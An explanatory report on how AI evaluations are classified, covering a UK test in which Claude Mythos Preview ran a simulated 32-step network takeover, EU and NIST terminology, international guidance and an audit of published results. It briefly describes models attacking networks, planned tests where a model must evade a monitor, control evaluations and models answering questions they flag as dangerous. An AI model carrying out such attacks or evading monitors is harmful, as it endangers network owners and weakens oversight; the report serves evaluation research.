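The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test how well AI models can carry out a long cyberattack. The full attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that it would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

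| Scheme | Most plausible label | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Capability evaluation of a general AI system | The institute reports results for a model |
| Frontier Model Forum, general | Benchmark of maximal capability | The label depends on which safeguards were active |
| Frontier Model Forum, biology | Benchmark, with no domain | All the domains are biological |
| Burden and colleagues | Both Evals and Benchmarking | The purpose fits one and the procedure the other |
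| Carro and colleagues | Evaluation of multi-step hacking ability | "Interactions" are only with a user or evaluator |
| Grey and Segerie | Dangerous capability, behavioural technique | The result is not an upper bound |
| Bordes and colleagues | Small, static safety test | Details of the tested model belong in a separate document |

The labels agree fairly well on what the institute measured. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the result shows what the model can do, not what it tends to do. The task also clearly counts as designed in every scheme that records where tasks come from.

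There is much less agreement about the method. The test looks like a benchmark because every model faces the same network and is scored by the number of steps it completes. But it also simulates an attacker, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as typical of red teaming. The confusion arises because in AI red teaming people attack a model to find its flaws, whereas in this test the model attacks a network. "Benchmark" is the better label because the institute wanted to learn about the attacker, not about flaws in a network it had built itself.

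On Burden and colleagues' dimensions, the test resembles two paradigms. It resembles Evals in its focus on danger, its designed task and its origin in computer security. It resembles Benchmarking in its fixed starting point, its objective scoring and its comparison of models. The institute's summaries of the results also fit several values. The average of 22 steps is an aggregate, a complete takeover is a best case, and a graph of progress against computing budget is close to what Burden and colleagues call a functional description.

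Under the Forum's general scheme, the test's objective depends on whether the model's safeguards were active, which the institute's post doesn't specify. If the institute tested the model without safeguards, it was looking for maximal capability. If the usual safeguards were active, the 3 successes in 10 show what the model could still do despite them, and the objective would be closer to that of a safeguard evaluation. The post also doesn't specify whether the tests took place before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. The Forum's scheme covers only evaluations before deployment, so it may not apply.

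The test fits Grey and Segerie's label of dangerous capability evaluation, but the label could mislead because they write that such evaluations give upper bounds on potential risks. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes), found that performance was still improving at that limit, and expects that a larger budget would have produced better results. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the attack was easier than one on a well-defended company. The institute concludes that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network. This is a lower bound for that kind of target, and the test gives no bound for well-defended ones.

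The institute plans future tests with active monitoring and a response to attacks as they happen. Although a model would have to evade a monitor, these would not be control evaluations in Grey and Segerie's sense, because the monitor would protect the target network. Control in their sense concerns the measures that a developer or user relies on to contain the model itself.

Some of the difficulties arise because the schemes were not designed with agents in mind. Carro and colleagues distinguish single-turn from multi-turn tests by how often the system interacts with a user or evaluator. But in the simulated attack, a person gives the model a single instruction, and the model then interacts mostly with computers on the network, perhaps thousands of times. Xia and colleagues deal with this better because they include access to tools in what a system evaluation examines. However, their list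 of organisations has no obvious place for a government institute. The nearest category is an "AI partner", which offers services such as evaluation and auditing.

### A newer version of the same model

The AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had not been able to complete that second attack.

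Most of the schemes would give the two tests identical labels. Only Carro and colleagues' framework has an entry for the version of the system under evaluation. Bordes and colleagues document the test itself and leave the tested system to a model card, which its developer publishes separately. A factsheet for "The Last Ones" would therefore stay the same whichever model was tested. That is sensible for a benchmark that hundreds of people will use, but anyone comparing the two results needs both documents and must know which checkpoint produced each result.

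Carro and colleagues also include an entry for statistical analysis, which helps here. The checkpoints succeeded in nine of 20 attempts on "The Last Ones". If they were equally good, the older one would have three or fewer of those nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. The improvement on that network alone is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. The newer checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower" strengthens the evidence.

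### "Orthogonal" dimensions and "comprehensive" schemes

Bordes and colleagues describe their five dimensions as orthogonal, which usually means that none helps predict another. They don't report a test of this, and their own descriptions give reasons to doubt it.

The evaluation's purpose is one of the entries under context. Bordes and colleagues explain that evaluations for developers favour speed and detailed diagnosis, while those for choosing between models favour standardisation, so purpose should predict a good deal about structure and method. Hidden test sets appear under two dimensions, structure and method. Whether different judges agree comes under alignment, but the question arises mainly when the method uses people or models as judges.

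They may mean only that the five dimensions answer different questions, just as height and weight are different facts about a person even though tall people tend to be heavier. The link between purpose and method would then not be a problem, but the repeated entry for hidden test sets would still be a small flaw.

Their evidence is three completed factsheets, for ImageNet, a coding test called HumanEval, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The factsheets show that one form can describe three quite different benchmarks, but not whether two people would fill it in the same way. The ImageNet factsheet suggests that they might not. It lists the size as "Large", which Bordes and colleagues define as 100,000 to a million examples, but it also gives a total of 14 million images, which is "Very Large" by their definition. "Large" would be right for the test set of 100,000 images, so the answer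 depends on which images the person filling in the form counts.

Carro and colleagues more cautiously call their framework "not exhaustive" but "intended to be comprehensive", meaning it should cover every aspect a capability evaluation might have. They applied it to three papers and suggest that future work analyse a wider range and refine the framework. Their distinction between picking an answer and producing one comes from Burden and colleagues, so its presence in both schemes isn't independent evidence that it matters. It may still be worth recording, because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question.

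Xia and colleagues present their taxonomy as a basis for comprehensive evaluation, but acknowledge that it doesn't fully address how the level of an evaluation (model or system) interacts with its context (general or specific to one use). In response, they map evaluations to stages of development and to the organisations involved, but leave an integrated framework to later work. They illustrate the categories with examples but don't apply them to a collection of evaluations, so they offer no evidence of how often real evaluations would fail to fit.

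The Frontier Model Forum says its biology scheme "encapsulates the current field", and it came closer to testing this claim by listing 18 public documents with a method for each. Six have two methods, largely because the Forum classified whole documents, such as model cards, that report several evaluations. But the list doesn't give domains, so it tests only half of the scheme. The Forum also expects developers to need new types of evaluation that fit none of its categories.

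Grey and Segerie treat some of their dimensions as related. They expect capability to be measured mainly with behavioural techniques, which examine a model's output, and think measuring propensity may require internal techniques, which examine the computations behind that output. They say the vast majority of current evaluations are behavioural. The division by technique therefore puts nearly all of them in one class, though it could become more useful if interpretability research advances.

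Burden and colleagues have the best evidence for their scheme. They applied all 11 dimensions to their whole sample and found that one dimension didn't help and one distinction was hard to apply, problems that a trial on three cases would be unlikely to reveal. They also claim the least for their scheme, describing the paradigms as an attempt to map the field and not as rigid categories.

Two people could test a scheme's stronger claims without much difficulty by separately classifying 100 evaluations that its designers had never considered. The results would show how complete and reliable the scheme was, and comparing its dimensions in pairs would show how far one predicts another. Nobody appears to have done this for any of the seven schemes.

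Overlapping dimensions do little harm in a documentation form, where they add a few minutes of work. They do more harm when somebody uses the dimensions to look for missing kinds of evaluation, since a combination may be empty only because two of the dimensions record the same fact.

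## Terms set by laws, standards bodies and reporting schemes

The seven schemes are voluntary, but companies that sell AI in the European Union have to work with the terms in its AI Act. Laws and official standards could in principle settle the vocabulary, but so far they have established a good deal about how to run and report an evaluation and very little about which kinds of evaluation exist.

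### Two definitions and two uses of "evaluation" in the AI Act

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different systems. This definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

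The Act has no separate definition of "AI model". A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, states that a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is therefore a system, and a downloaded file of parameters is a model, but a test harness is harder to classify. ARC Prize's Standard harness isn't a user interface, yet Astra couldn't have played the games without it. The question rarely affects a company's legal duties, which depend on what it puts on the market. It matters more when the company offers a test result as evidence about its model, because some of the result may be due to the harness.

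The Act uses "evaluation" for two activities. Under Article 51, one criterion for classifying a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk is whether it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These capabilities are evaluated with suitable technical tools, such as indicators and benchmarks. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, to identify and reduce systemic risks.

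If a new model does about as well as the leading ones on ten science benchmarks, that is good evidence under Article 51, which requires a comparison with other models. It is weak evidence under Article 55, because it doesn't show whether somebody could get the model to help with a weapon. A week of red teaming would be more useful under Article 55 but nearly useless under Article 51. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), so a provider can have duties under Article 55 before anyone has evaluated the model.

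Article 55 doesn't name any standardised protocols. Until a European standard exists, providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code gives examples of suitable methods, including question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies and simulations, and lets providers choose among them. But according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, this means the result must be sound for the test itself, hold outside it, and come out the same when someone repeats the work.

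These requirements apply to every method, but they are far easier to meet with some than with others. Another laboratory could rerun a benchmark in a few days. It would have to recruit about 150 new people to repeat the eight-week trial with novices, and the same models might no longer be available.

### NIST's drafts

In the United States, NIST is writing voluntary guidance for one type of evaluation at a time. In January 2026 it released the first draft of AI 800-2, which covers choosing benchmarks for automated evaluations of language models, running them and reporting the results. The draft ends with a glossary, and NIST asked the public which other terms it should define and when benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective but are useful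 to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The international network's guidance, published in July, still cites AI 800-2 as an initial public draft.

A companion publication, AI 800-3, shows how a precise definition can help by separating benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of that kind. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST warns that the two can differ and need different calculations. Suppose a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no margin of error. For generalized accuracy, the 100 questions are only a sample, so the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%. Two evaluators could therefore correctly report different margins of error for the same answers.

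NIST estimated generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, which treat the chance of a correct answer as depending on both the language model and the difficulty of the question. It tried this method in a simulation and on results from 22 leading language models on three popular benchmarks. The method quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression, and showed which questions were hardest.

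NIST is still defining "testing", "evaluation", "verification" and "validation" (TEVV), although its AI Risk Management Framework has called for TEVV since 2023. In 2025 it invited comments on an outline for an overarching TEVV standard, meant to fit with current and future AI testing standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. In August 2026 it published another draft, described in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), and asked the public how to define each of the four terms.

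The TEVV-Athlon is a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Each assessment uses "events" and "tools" to produce data on "blocks", which relate to what the organisation wants to measure. NIST made the method customisable because people use AI in many different ways. A hospital and a bank could both follow it correctly and end up with tests that have nothing in common. The method therefore standardises how organisations design assessments but doesn't make the results comparable.

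NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft in November, this one on uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. The NIST centre that drafted AI 800-2, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. People looking for NIST's guidance on evaluation now have to search under both terms, although the change of name doesn't affect what anyone measures.

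"Uplift" needs a definition more urgently. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed in partnership with the renamed centre. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. But the article reports scores for about 30 models, which were generally right about 50% of the time, with the best at roughly 67%. Those scores measure the models' capability, not a novice's uplift. DualChem also measures a propensity by recording whether models answer questions that they themselves flag as potentially dangerous, which they usually do.

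### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

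The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised the discussions in February 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement:

- Evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they start.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should decide whether to test a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and prepare the model accordingly.
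- Even with few resources, they should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each evaluation separately.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Evaluators should estimate uncertainty and make test conditions resemble real use.
- They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work better in some than in others.

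NIST (2026) calls this consensus "preliminary". All eight points concern how to conduct or report an evaluation, and none requires the members to agree on types of evaluation. The third point comes closest, because a test of best performance and a test of expected use measure different things even if they use the same questions. The fifth would also help with classification, because a report that merges several tests into one result can't be given a single value on each dimension.

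AISI also lists five questions that the members and AI companies left open. One is whether evaluations should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the property under test could lead to harm. The others are what evaluators with limited resources should do first, how much information to share, how to test systems as well as models, and how flexible report templates should be.

The question about templates is partly about classification. A rigid template works only if all evaluations have the same important features. A field for temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is useful for a benchmark but makes little sense for a trial in which people chat with several companies' products. A field for the number of participants is useful for the trial but not for the benchmark. If a template is flexible enough to suit both, two evaluators can fill it in so differently that nobody can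 compare their reports. A separate template for each type of evaluation would avoid this, but the members would first have to agree on the types.

By the time the network met again, in Seoul in July 2026, its members had written about three of the five questions. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes Singapore's advice on testing systems and posts by the Canadian and French institutes. The French institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first identify the decision their work will inform and the result that would change it, then start with light tests. The Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would let evaluators withhold sensitive details such as successful jailbreaks or test questions about biological weapons. None of the three posts addresses report templates.

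### Guidance for automated evaluations

The network also finished its first best-practice document, dated 24 July in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests on models and score the answers automatically. The network lists several kinds of evaluation that the document doesn't cover, and this list is the closest its members have to a shared official list of evaluation types.

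| Type | What sets it apart | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluation | No person judges the individual answers | Yes |
| Safeguard or red-team testing | The tester looks for vulnerabilities | No |
| Agentic evaluation | The test is of an agent that uses tools or works on long tasks | No |
| Expert capability assessment | Judging the work takes specialist knowledge | No |
| Propensity evaluation | The test measures how likely a behaviour is | No |
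| Human uplift study | People with AI are compared with a status quo, such as internet search | No |

The document also excludes "open-world evaluations", an emerging field that it doesn't define.

The types overlap because each is defined by a different feature. The WildChat ranking, for example, was an automated test because a model graded the replies, and a propensity evaluation because it measured how often models misbehaved. The network acknowledges that evaluators can automate some red teaming and that much of its advice also applies to agents. The list is adequate for telling readers what the document covers, but anyone using it to sort evaluations would keep finding tests that belonged in two rows.

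Even the word "evaluation" has an unusual meaning in this document. The network uses it for a set of tasks that a tester gives to a model, and calls the work as a whole a "testing run". According to a footnote, other people often call the set of tasks a "benchmark" and the whole activity an "evaluation". NIST's draft has "benchmark" in its title, so readers have to translate between the two documents. NIST also uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls "capability elicitation", the process of getting a model to perform at the level the test requires.

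The network's practical advice on comparing models is more precise than its vocabulary. It says that evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but that whether they should also produce the answers in the same way depends on their aim. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from the same scoring rule but different ways of producing the moves.

Evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model risk tuning them to the test questions. The network therefore suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. It calls these proportions a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of questions matters more.

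This protection makes the result less precise, because fewer questions are left to measure it. A benchmark of 200 questions might be split into 4 for experiments, 150 for tuning and 46 for the result. If the model gets 70% right, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 46 questions, compared with about 6 with all 200. An evaluator who doesn't adjust anything can use all 200 for the result, but may underestimate the model.

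Much of the remaining advice is that evaluators should record the model's version, the company that served it, the level of reasoning effort, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were active. They can do this without deciding what type of evaluation they have run.

### Recording attributes without agreeing on types

A reporting scheme can build on this idea by listing the facts that should accompany every result and letting readers group the results as they like. A regulator could select tests run without safeguards, and a buyer could select tests done by outsiders, even if they had no common name for either group. Eval Factsheets is one of many such schemes. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares its own scheme with 15 earlier schemes and tools, including the similarly named EvalCards. It notes that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by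 hand, so its scheme collects most of the information automatically from material that is already published.

The researchers reviewed 748 papers to decide what a good report should contain, and kept 52, all published between 2020 and 2025. Two reviewers independently extracted and coded 730 recommendations from these papers. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.865 and 0.895 for questions with a single answer, much higher than in Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks. But the reviewers were coding written advice, for example by its type and intent, so this doesn't show that people would agree as closely about evaluations.

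The recommendations fall under five headings, one for each stage of an evaluation: design, preparation, execution, later use and maintenance, and publication. The researchers then interviewed technical evaluators, engineers and people in policy roles to find out which items were essential to their work and which were only helpful.

Leaderboards usually report a model, a benchmark and a score. Reuel and colleagues replace the benchmark's name with a path through five levels. Their example is GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

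| Level | Meaning | Entry for the GPT-5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | A dataset with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of a benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the score covers a particular part of a 500-problem version of MATH, as reported by a particular index. If another source gives a lower score for "MATH", that may be because the two sources used different problems.

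The five levels still involve some classification. A family is a group of benchmarks that measure the same thing or share a method or origin, so someone has to judge what each benchmark measures. The researchers have avoided classifying evaluations by method or purpose, but they tag every benchmark with one or more of 18 subject categories, derived from another team's taxonomy, so that users can filter the results.

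The levels also don't include the harness, so Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 would share a path unless somebody entered each harness as a split. Instead, the cards use a separate signal to show when results differ in setup. Other signals show whether settings needed to repeat a test are missing, how complete the documentation is, and whether the result came from the developer or an outsider.

### An audit of public results

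The results in Evaluation Cards come from Every Eval Ever, a community repository with a common format for evaluation records. Its software converts the output of several popular testing tools into that format. A record can include settings such as temperature, maximum reply length and the prompt template, and it specifies whether the evaluation was run by the developer, an outsider or both jointly. A second source, Auto-BenchmarkCards, uses a language model to write benchmark descriptions from the benchmarks' papers and online documentation.

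Reuel and colleagues used the cards to audit about 102,000 results, contributed by 30 organisations, for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These results cover less than 3% of the nearly 3.7 million possible model-benchmark pairs.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one basic reproducibility field | 96.5% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% |
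| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |
| Groups of comparable results from several organisations whose scores differ by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% |

In the 96.5% figure, a record that lacks only the maximum reply length counts the same as one with no settings at all, so the figure doesn't mean that all those results are impossible to reproduce. Some evaluators may also have kept the settings without publishing them, or published them where the software didn't look. But if people can't find a setting in the public record, they can't use it to repeat the test, even if the evaluator recorded it. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the developers' reports contained 0.0% of the fields and the outsiders' reports contained 16.6%.

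The median of 10.7% depends on the researchers' list of fields, and a shorter list of the most common fields would have produced a higher figure. Benchmark designers couldn't have planned for a list that didn't exist yet. The figure is better evidence that the records are too sparse for detailed comparison than that the designers were careless.

The disagreement between organisations is probably the most important finding for someone who relies on published scores, but it comes from a small and unusual part of the data. Only 1.8% of the pairs have results from more than one party, and these are likely to involve well-known models and popular benchmarks, so nobody can tell whether organisations would disagree as often about the rest. A difference also isn't necessarily an error. Two organisations may have used different prompts or levels of effort, and the missing fields are often the ones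 that would show whether they did.

Another difficulty with automatic collection is that the same model can appear under different names, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". The software maps these names to one identifier so that the model's results stay in one entry. But OpenAI used "gpt-4" for different dated versions over time, and "gpt-4-0613" is only one of them, so merging the names can combine results from models that behave differently.

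Evaluation Cards is also limited to evaluations that resemble benchmarks. The laboratory trial with novices has no dataset and no single model, so it can't have a complete path through the five levels. Deployment simulation has a model and a scoring rule, but its conversations are private and change with each release. Both could have records with other fields, such as the number of participants or the dates of the traffic, but someone would have to sort evaluations into types by deciding which ones need which fields.

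## Why no classification has become standard

There are six plausible explanations for the lack of a common classification, and nobody appears to have measured how much each contributes. The closest study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), reports the main difficulties described by people who evaluate products built on language models, but it doesn't cover why the whole field lacks a scheme. Any ranking of the explanations is therefore inference. Each has testable implications, though, and there is at least some evidence on all six.

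### Different words and different needs

Perhaps separate research communities simply use the same words differently. If so, people should disagree mostly with members of other fields and agree fairly well within their own. Fields do disagree with each other, and Xia and colleagues tried to settle some of these disagreements with a common vocabulary. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, data scientists and AI engineers sometimes couldn't agree on what they were trying to achieve by evaluating a product.

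People in the same field also disagree. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how three organisations working on AI risks use the term "uplift". RAND, a research institute, uses it for any improvement in people's performance that comes from access to AI. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute described uplift studies as tests of how bad actors might use AI to do harm. Anthropic also focuses on dangerous uses, such as chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't define the method. The AI Security Institute's own trial on ordinary workplace tasks was an uplift study by RAND's definition but not by the institute's 2024 description.

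The same problem exists within explainable AI, a fairly small field concerned with making the reasons for a model's output understandable. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025, reports that researchers use the same name for different measures and different names for measures of the same property.

Evaluators probably need a reason to change their terms as well as a glossary of better ones. Xia and colleagues published such a glossary in 2024, but two years later the international network still had to explain in a footnote that other people call its "evaluation" a benchmark. This suggests that vocabulary may not be the main obstacle, though many evaluators may never have seen the glossary.

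Another explanation is that developers, buyers, regulators and scientists need different groupings. A scheme that suits one of them would then be awkward for another, even if both understand all its terms. El Filali and Bedar distinguish three aims. A builder repeats a test after changing how a model is trained, and worries if the score drops by 20 points, whatever it was before. A user wants to know which model ranks highest. A scientist wants to know what abilities today's models have. All three could use the same benchmark, but the builder would group it with other regression tests and the scientist with other tests of reasoning.

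Some of these needs conflict. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, points out that once developers have trained a model to do better on a test, they can't use that test to prove that the model has the ability it measures. An auditor may have to keep a test secret so that developers can't cheat, but then the public can't examine the method.

People can have different needs even within one company. Ten participants in *Results-Actionability Gap* had trouble agreeing with their colleagues on the aims of an evaluation. One team chose to measure "groundedness", roughly whether an answer is based on the source material, because it was the construct they were "rejecting the least". The 12 practitioners interviewed for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), who measure harms such as stereotyping, often couldn't use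 publicly available tests. Some tests didn't measure what they wanted to know, and practical or institutional barriers kept them from using others that were useful. The researchers warn that the 12 probably don't represent practitioners in general.

Different needs are a good explanation for the lack of a single tree of categories, but not for the lack of a shared list of facts. People who need different groupings can still use the same facts, just as travellers can sort one list of hotels by price or by distance from the station. Burden and colleagues labelled work from several disciplines on a single set of dimensions, so a shared description is at least feasible.

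### Changing systems and disputed constructs

The kind of system being evaluated also keeps changing, most recently from models to agents. Schemes designed for models fit agents badly, as we would expect if this change were the main obstacle to a standard. For example, Carro and colleagues' framework has no good place for an agent that interacts mostly with other computers.

El Filali and Bedar point out that a tester has to check an agent's behaviour throughout a task as well as its final answer. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 50-step task without an error only about 36% of the time (0.98^50). "Accuracy" could refer to either the per-step rate or the whole-task rate.

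Benchmarks are also becoming obsolete more quickly. El Filali and Bedar cite Ofir Press, creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, who considers a new benchmark useless if the best model already scores 80% on it. He recommends benchmarks on which the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%.

But changes like these affect the values in a classification more than its dimensions. Adding "agent" to the list of objects doesn't change how evaluators record the date of a test or the source of its data. A benchmark that becomes too easy stays in the same class. The confusion over explainability metrics appears in surveys from as early as 2021, before agents were in wide use.

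Disputes about constructs may be harder to resolve. If they are the main obstacle, we would expect evaluators to agree about what they tested, when they tested it and where the data came from, but disagree about which property they measured. El Filali and Bedar consider evaluations of abilities such as reasoning the most fragile kind, because no framework for defining these abilities is widely accepted, even for humans. Abdu and Jacobs think some disputes are political. Anyone designing a test of safety or fairness has to decide whose harms matter and which cultural norms to respect, and people can disagree about those choices however much data they have.

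In the ten evaluations coded on the four dimensions, the construct was in doubt only half as often as the object or the data source, which counts against this explanation. The evidence is weak because the coding used four very broad constructs, and a label such as "capability" hides any dispute about what reasoning is. But it suggests that people could agree on broad classes while still arguing about narrow ones.

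### Thin records and missing authority

Published records of past evaluations omit many details, possibly too many for anyone to classify the evaluations. Manheim complains that many AI companies release too little for outsiders to understand what they evaluated, that many academic projects don't release their code or results, and that reports sometimes omit the model's version or tools. Reuel and colleagues found basic settings missing from nearly all the public results they audited.

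Readers can easily misclassify a result when details are missing from the report. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a paper on the repository of the same name, describes different scores that turned out to come from different harnesses. If neither report had named its harness, a reader would have put both results in the same class and might have dismissed one as a mistake.

Thin records don't seem to be the main obstacle, though, because even well-documented evaluations can be hard to classify. OpenAI published a great deal about its deployment simulation, yet people classifying it could still disagree about whether it tested a model or a system. Poor records of old evaluations also don't prevent people from agreeing on categories for new ones. The lack of agreed categories may even cause the thin records, since evaluators can't know which facts people will need to classify their work.

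The remaining explanation is that no organisation has both the authority to impose a scheme and an incentive to do so. That would explain why there have been many voluntary proposals and little adoption. Abdu and Jacobs contrast AI evaluations with official standards, which experts develop by consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has strict voting procedures and rules for balanced representation. The Internet Engineering Task Force accepts "rough consensus", but still has a process for reaching it. AI evaluations mostly appear one at a time, without any such process, and often come from the companies that sell the systems.

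These companies have the most influence over how people evaluate AI, but they benefit from the present confusion. Abdu and Jacobs point out that without agreement on which evaluations to use for which purpose, a company can pick the ones that suit it.

Regulators have more authority, but El Filali and Bedar say they deliberately leave the technical details to industry, as in the EU's AI Act, because evaluation is changing quickly and detailed rules would soon be out of date.

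AI researchers have voluntarily adopted some common practices. *Every Eval Ever* mentions model cards, datasheets for datasets and shared benchmarks such as GLUE, a set of language tests. Manheim, who helped to lead an effort to build consensus on evaluation practices, says that most of the better practices are already agreed on in principle, and that ISO is developing a standard for evaluating language models. Voluntary adoption is harder for a classification, because it is useful only if most people adopt the same one, whereas a company can publish a useful model card even if its competitors don't.

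### The phases of clinical trials

Drug testing once had many of the same problems, and it now has categories that most doctors recognise. *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, by Junod, a historian at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows that voluntary efforts came first. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a council that evaluated drugs and gave a seal to those it accepted. Manufacturers had an incentive to take part because only drugs with the seal could be advertised in the association's journal. But the council had no money for clinical studies and no power to require them. The association ended the programme in 1955, and drug advertising in its journals then grew enormously.

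Experts had meanwhile worked out much of the method. In 1948 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill published a randomised trial of streptomycin, an antibiotic, against tuberculosis. He and his North American colleagues then began to set out general criteria for drug tests and the stages of drug development. FDA scientists had published an outline of good trial methods in the 1940s, but offered it as "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation". Many researchers continued as before, and one expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group.

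The law changed after the discovery in 1961 that thalidomide, a popular sedative in Europe, caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer whose concerns had kept the drug off the American market, recalled that five or six years of fighting over new drug laws "suddenly melted away". In October 1962 Congress required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe, and allowed the FDA to set standards for every stage of testing. The FDA defined the phases more clearly in regulations published in January 1963. In 1967 Hafkenschiel's *Government Regulations and the Use of Drugs*, published in a Californian medical journal, described four phases of testing in humans.

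| Phase | Usual number of participants | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 80 | Find side effects and how they depend on the dose |
| II | Up to a few hundred | Get the first controlled evidence that the drug works for a particular use |
| III | Several hundred to several thousand | Weigh benefits against risks before approval |
| IV | Varies | Study the drug once it is on sale |

The 1963 regulations came 58 years after the voluntary seal and 15 years after Hill's trial, but only three months after Congress passed the law.

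The phases also affect what the regulator does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the FDA's review of a Phase 1 study focuses on safety. For Phases 2 and 3, it also considers the study's scientific quality and whether the results are likely to be good enough for approval. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* discusses a proposed rule that would let the agency halt a Phase 2 or 3 study, but not a Phase 1 study, because its design was clearly inadequate for its aims. A company therefore had to know which phase its study belonged to.

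The phases are a rather poor classification, however. In 1997 the International Council for Harmonisation, which then brought together regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States, issued guidance on clinical trials. FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on General Considerations for Clinical Trials* (1997) calls the phases an "inadequate basis" for classifying trials, because one type of trial may occur in several phases. For example, studies of how the body processes a drug usually take place in Phase I, but researchers also run them in the other three phases, and people sometimes still call these later studies "Phase I".

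The guidance recommends grouping trials by objective instead, but the phases are still in use. ICH's 2021 revision, *General considerations on clinical studies*, still has a section headed "Human Pharmacology (usually referred to as Phase 1)". *Phases of an investigation*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, also divides the testing of a new drug into three phases, which may overlap. Once regulators and companies base their decisions on a set of categories, a more logical set may not replace it.

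### The levels of software testing

Software engineers commonly distinguish four levels of testing, each of which helps them decide whether to go on to the next step. Unit tests check whether a single piece of code is ready to combine with others. Integration tests check whether the pieces work together, and system tests check whether the whole program meets its specification. Acceptance tests help the customer decide whether to take delivery.

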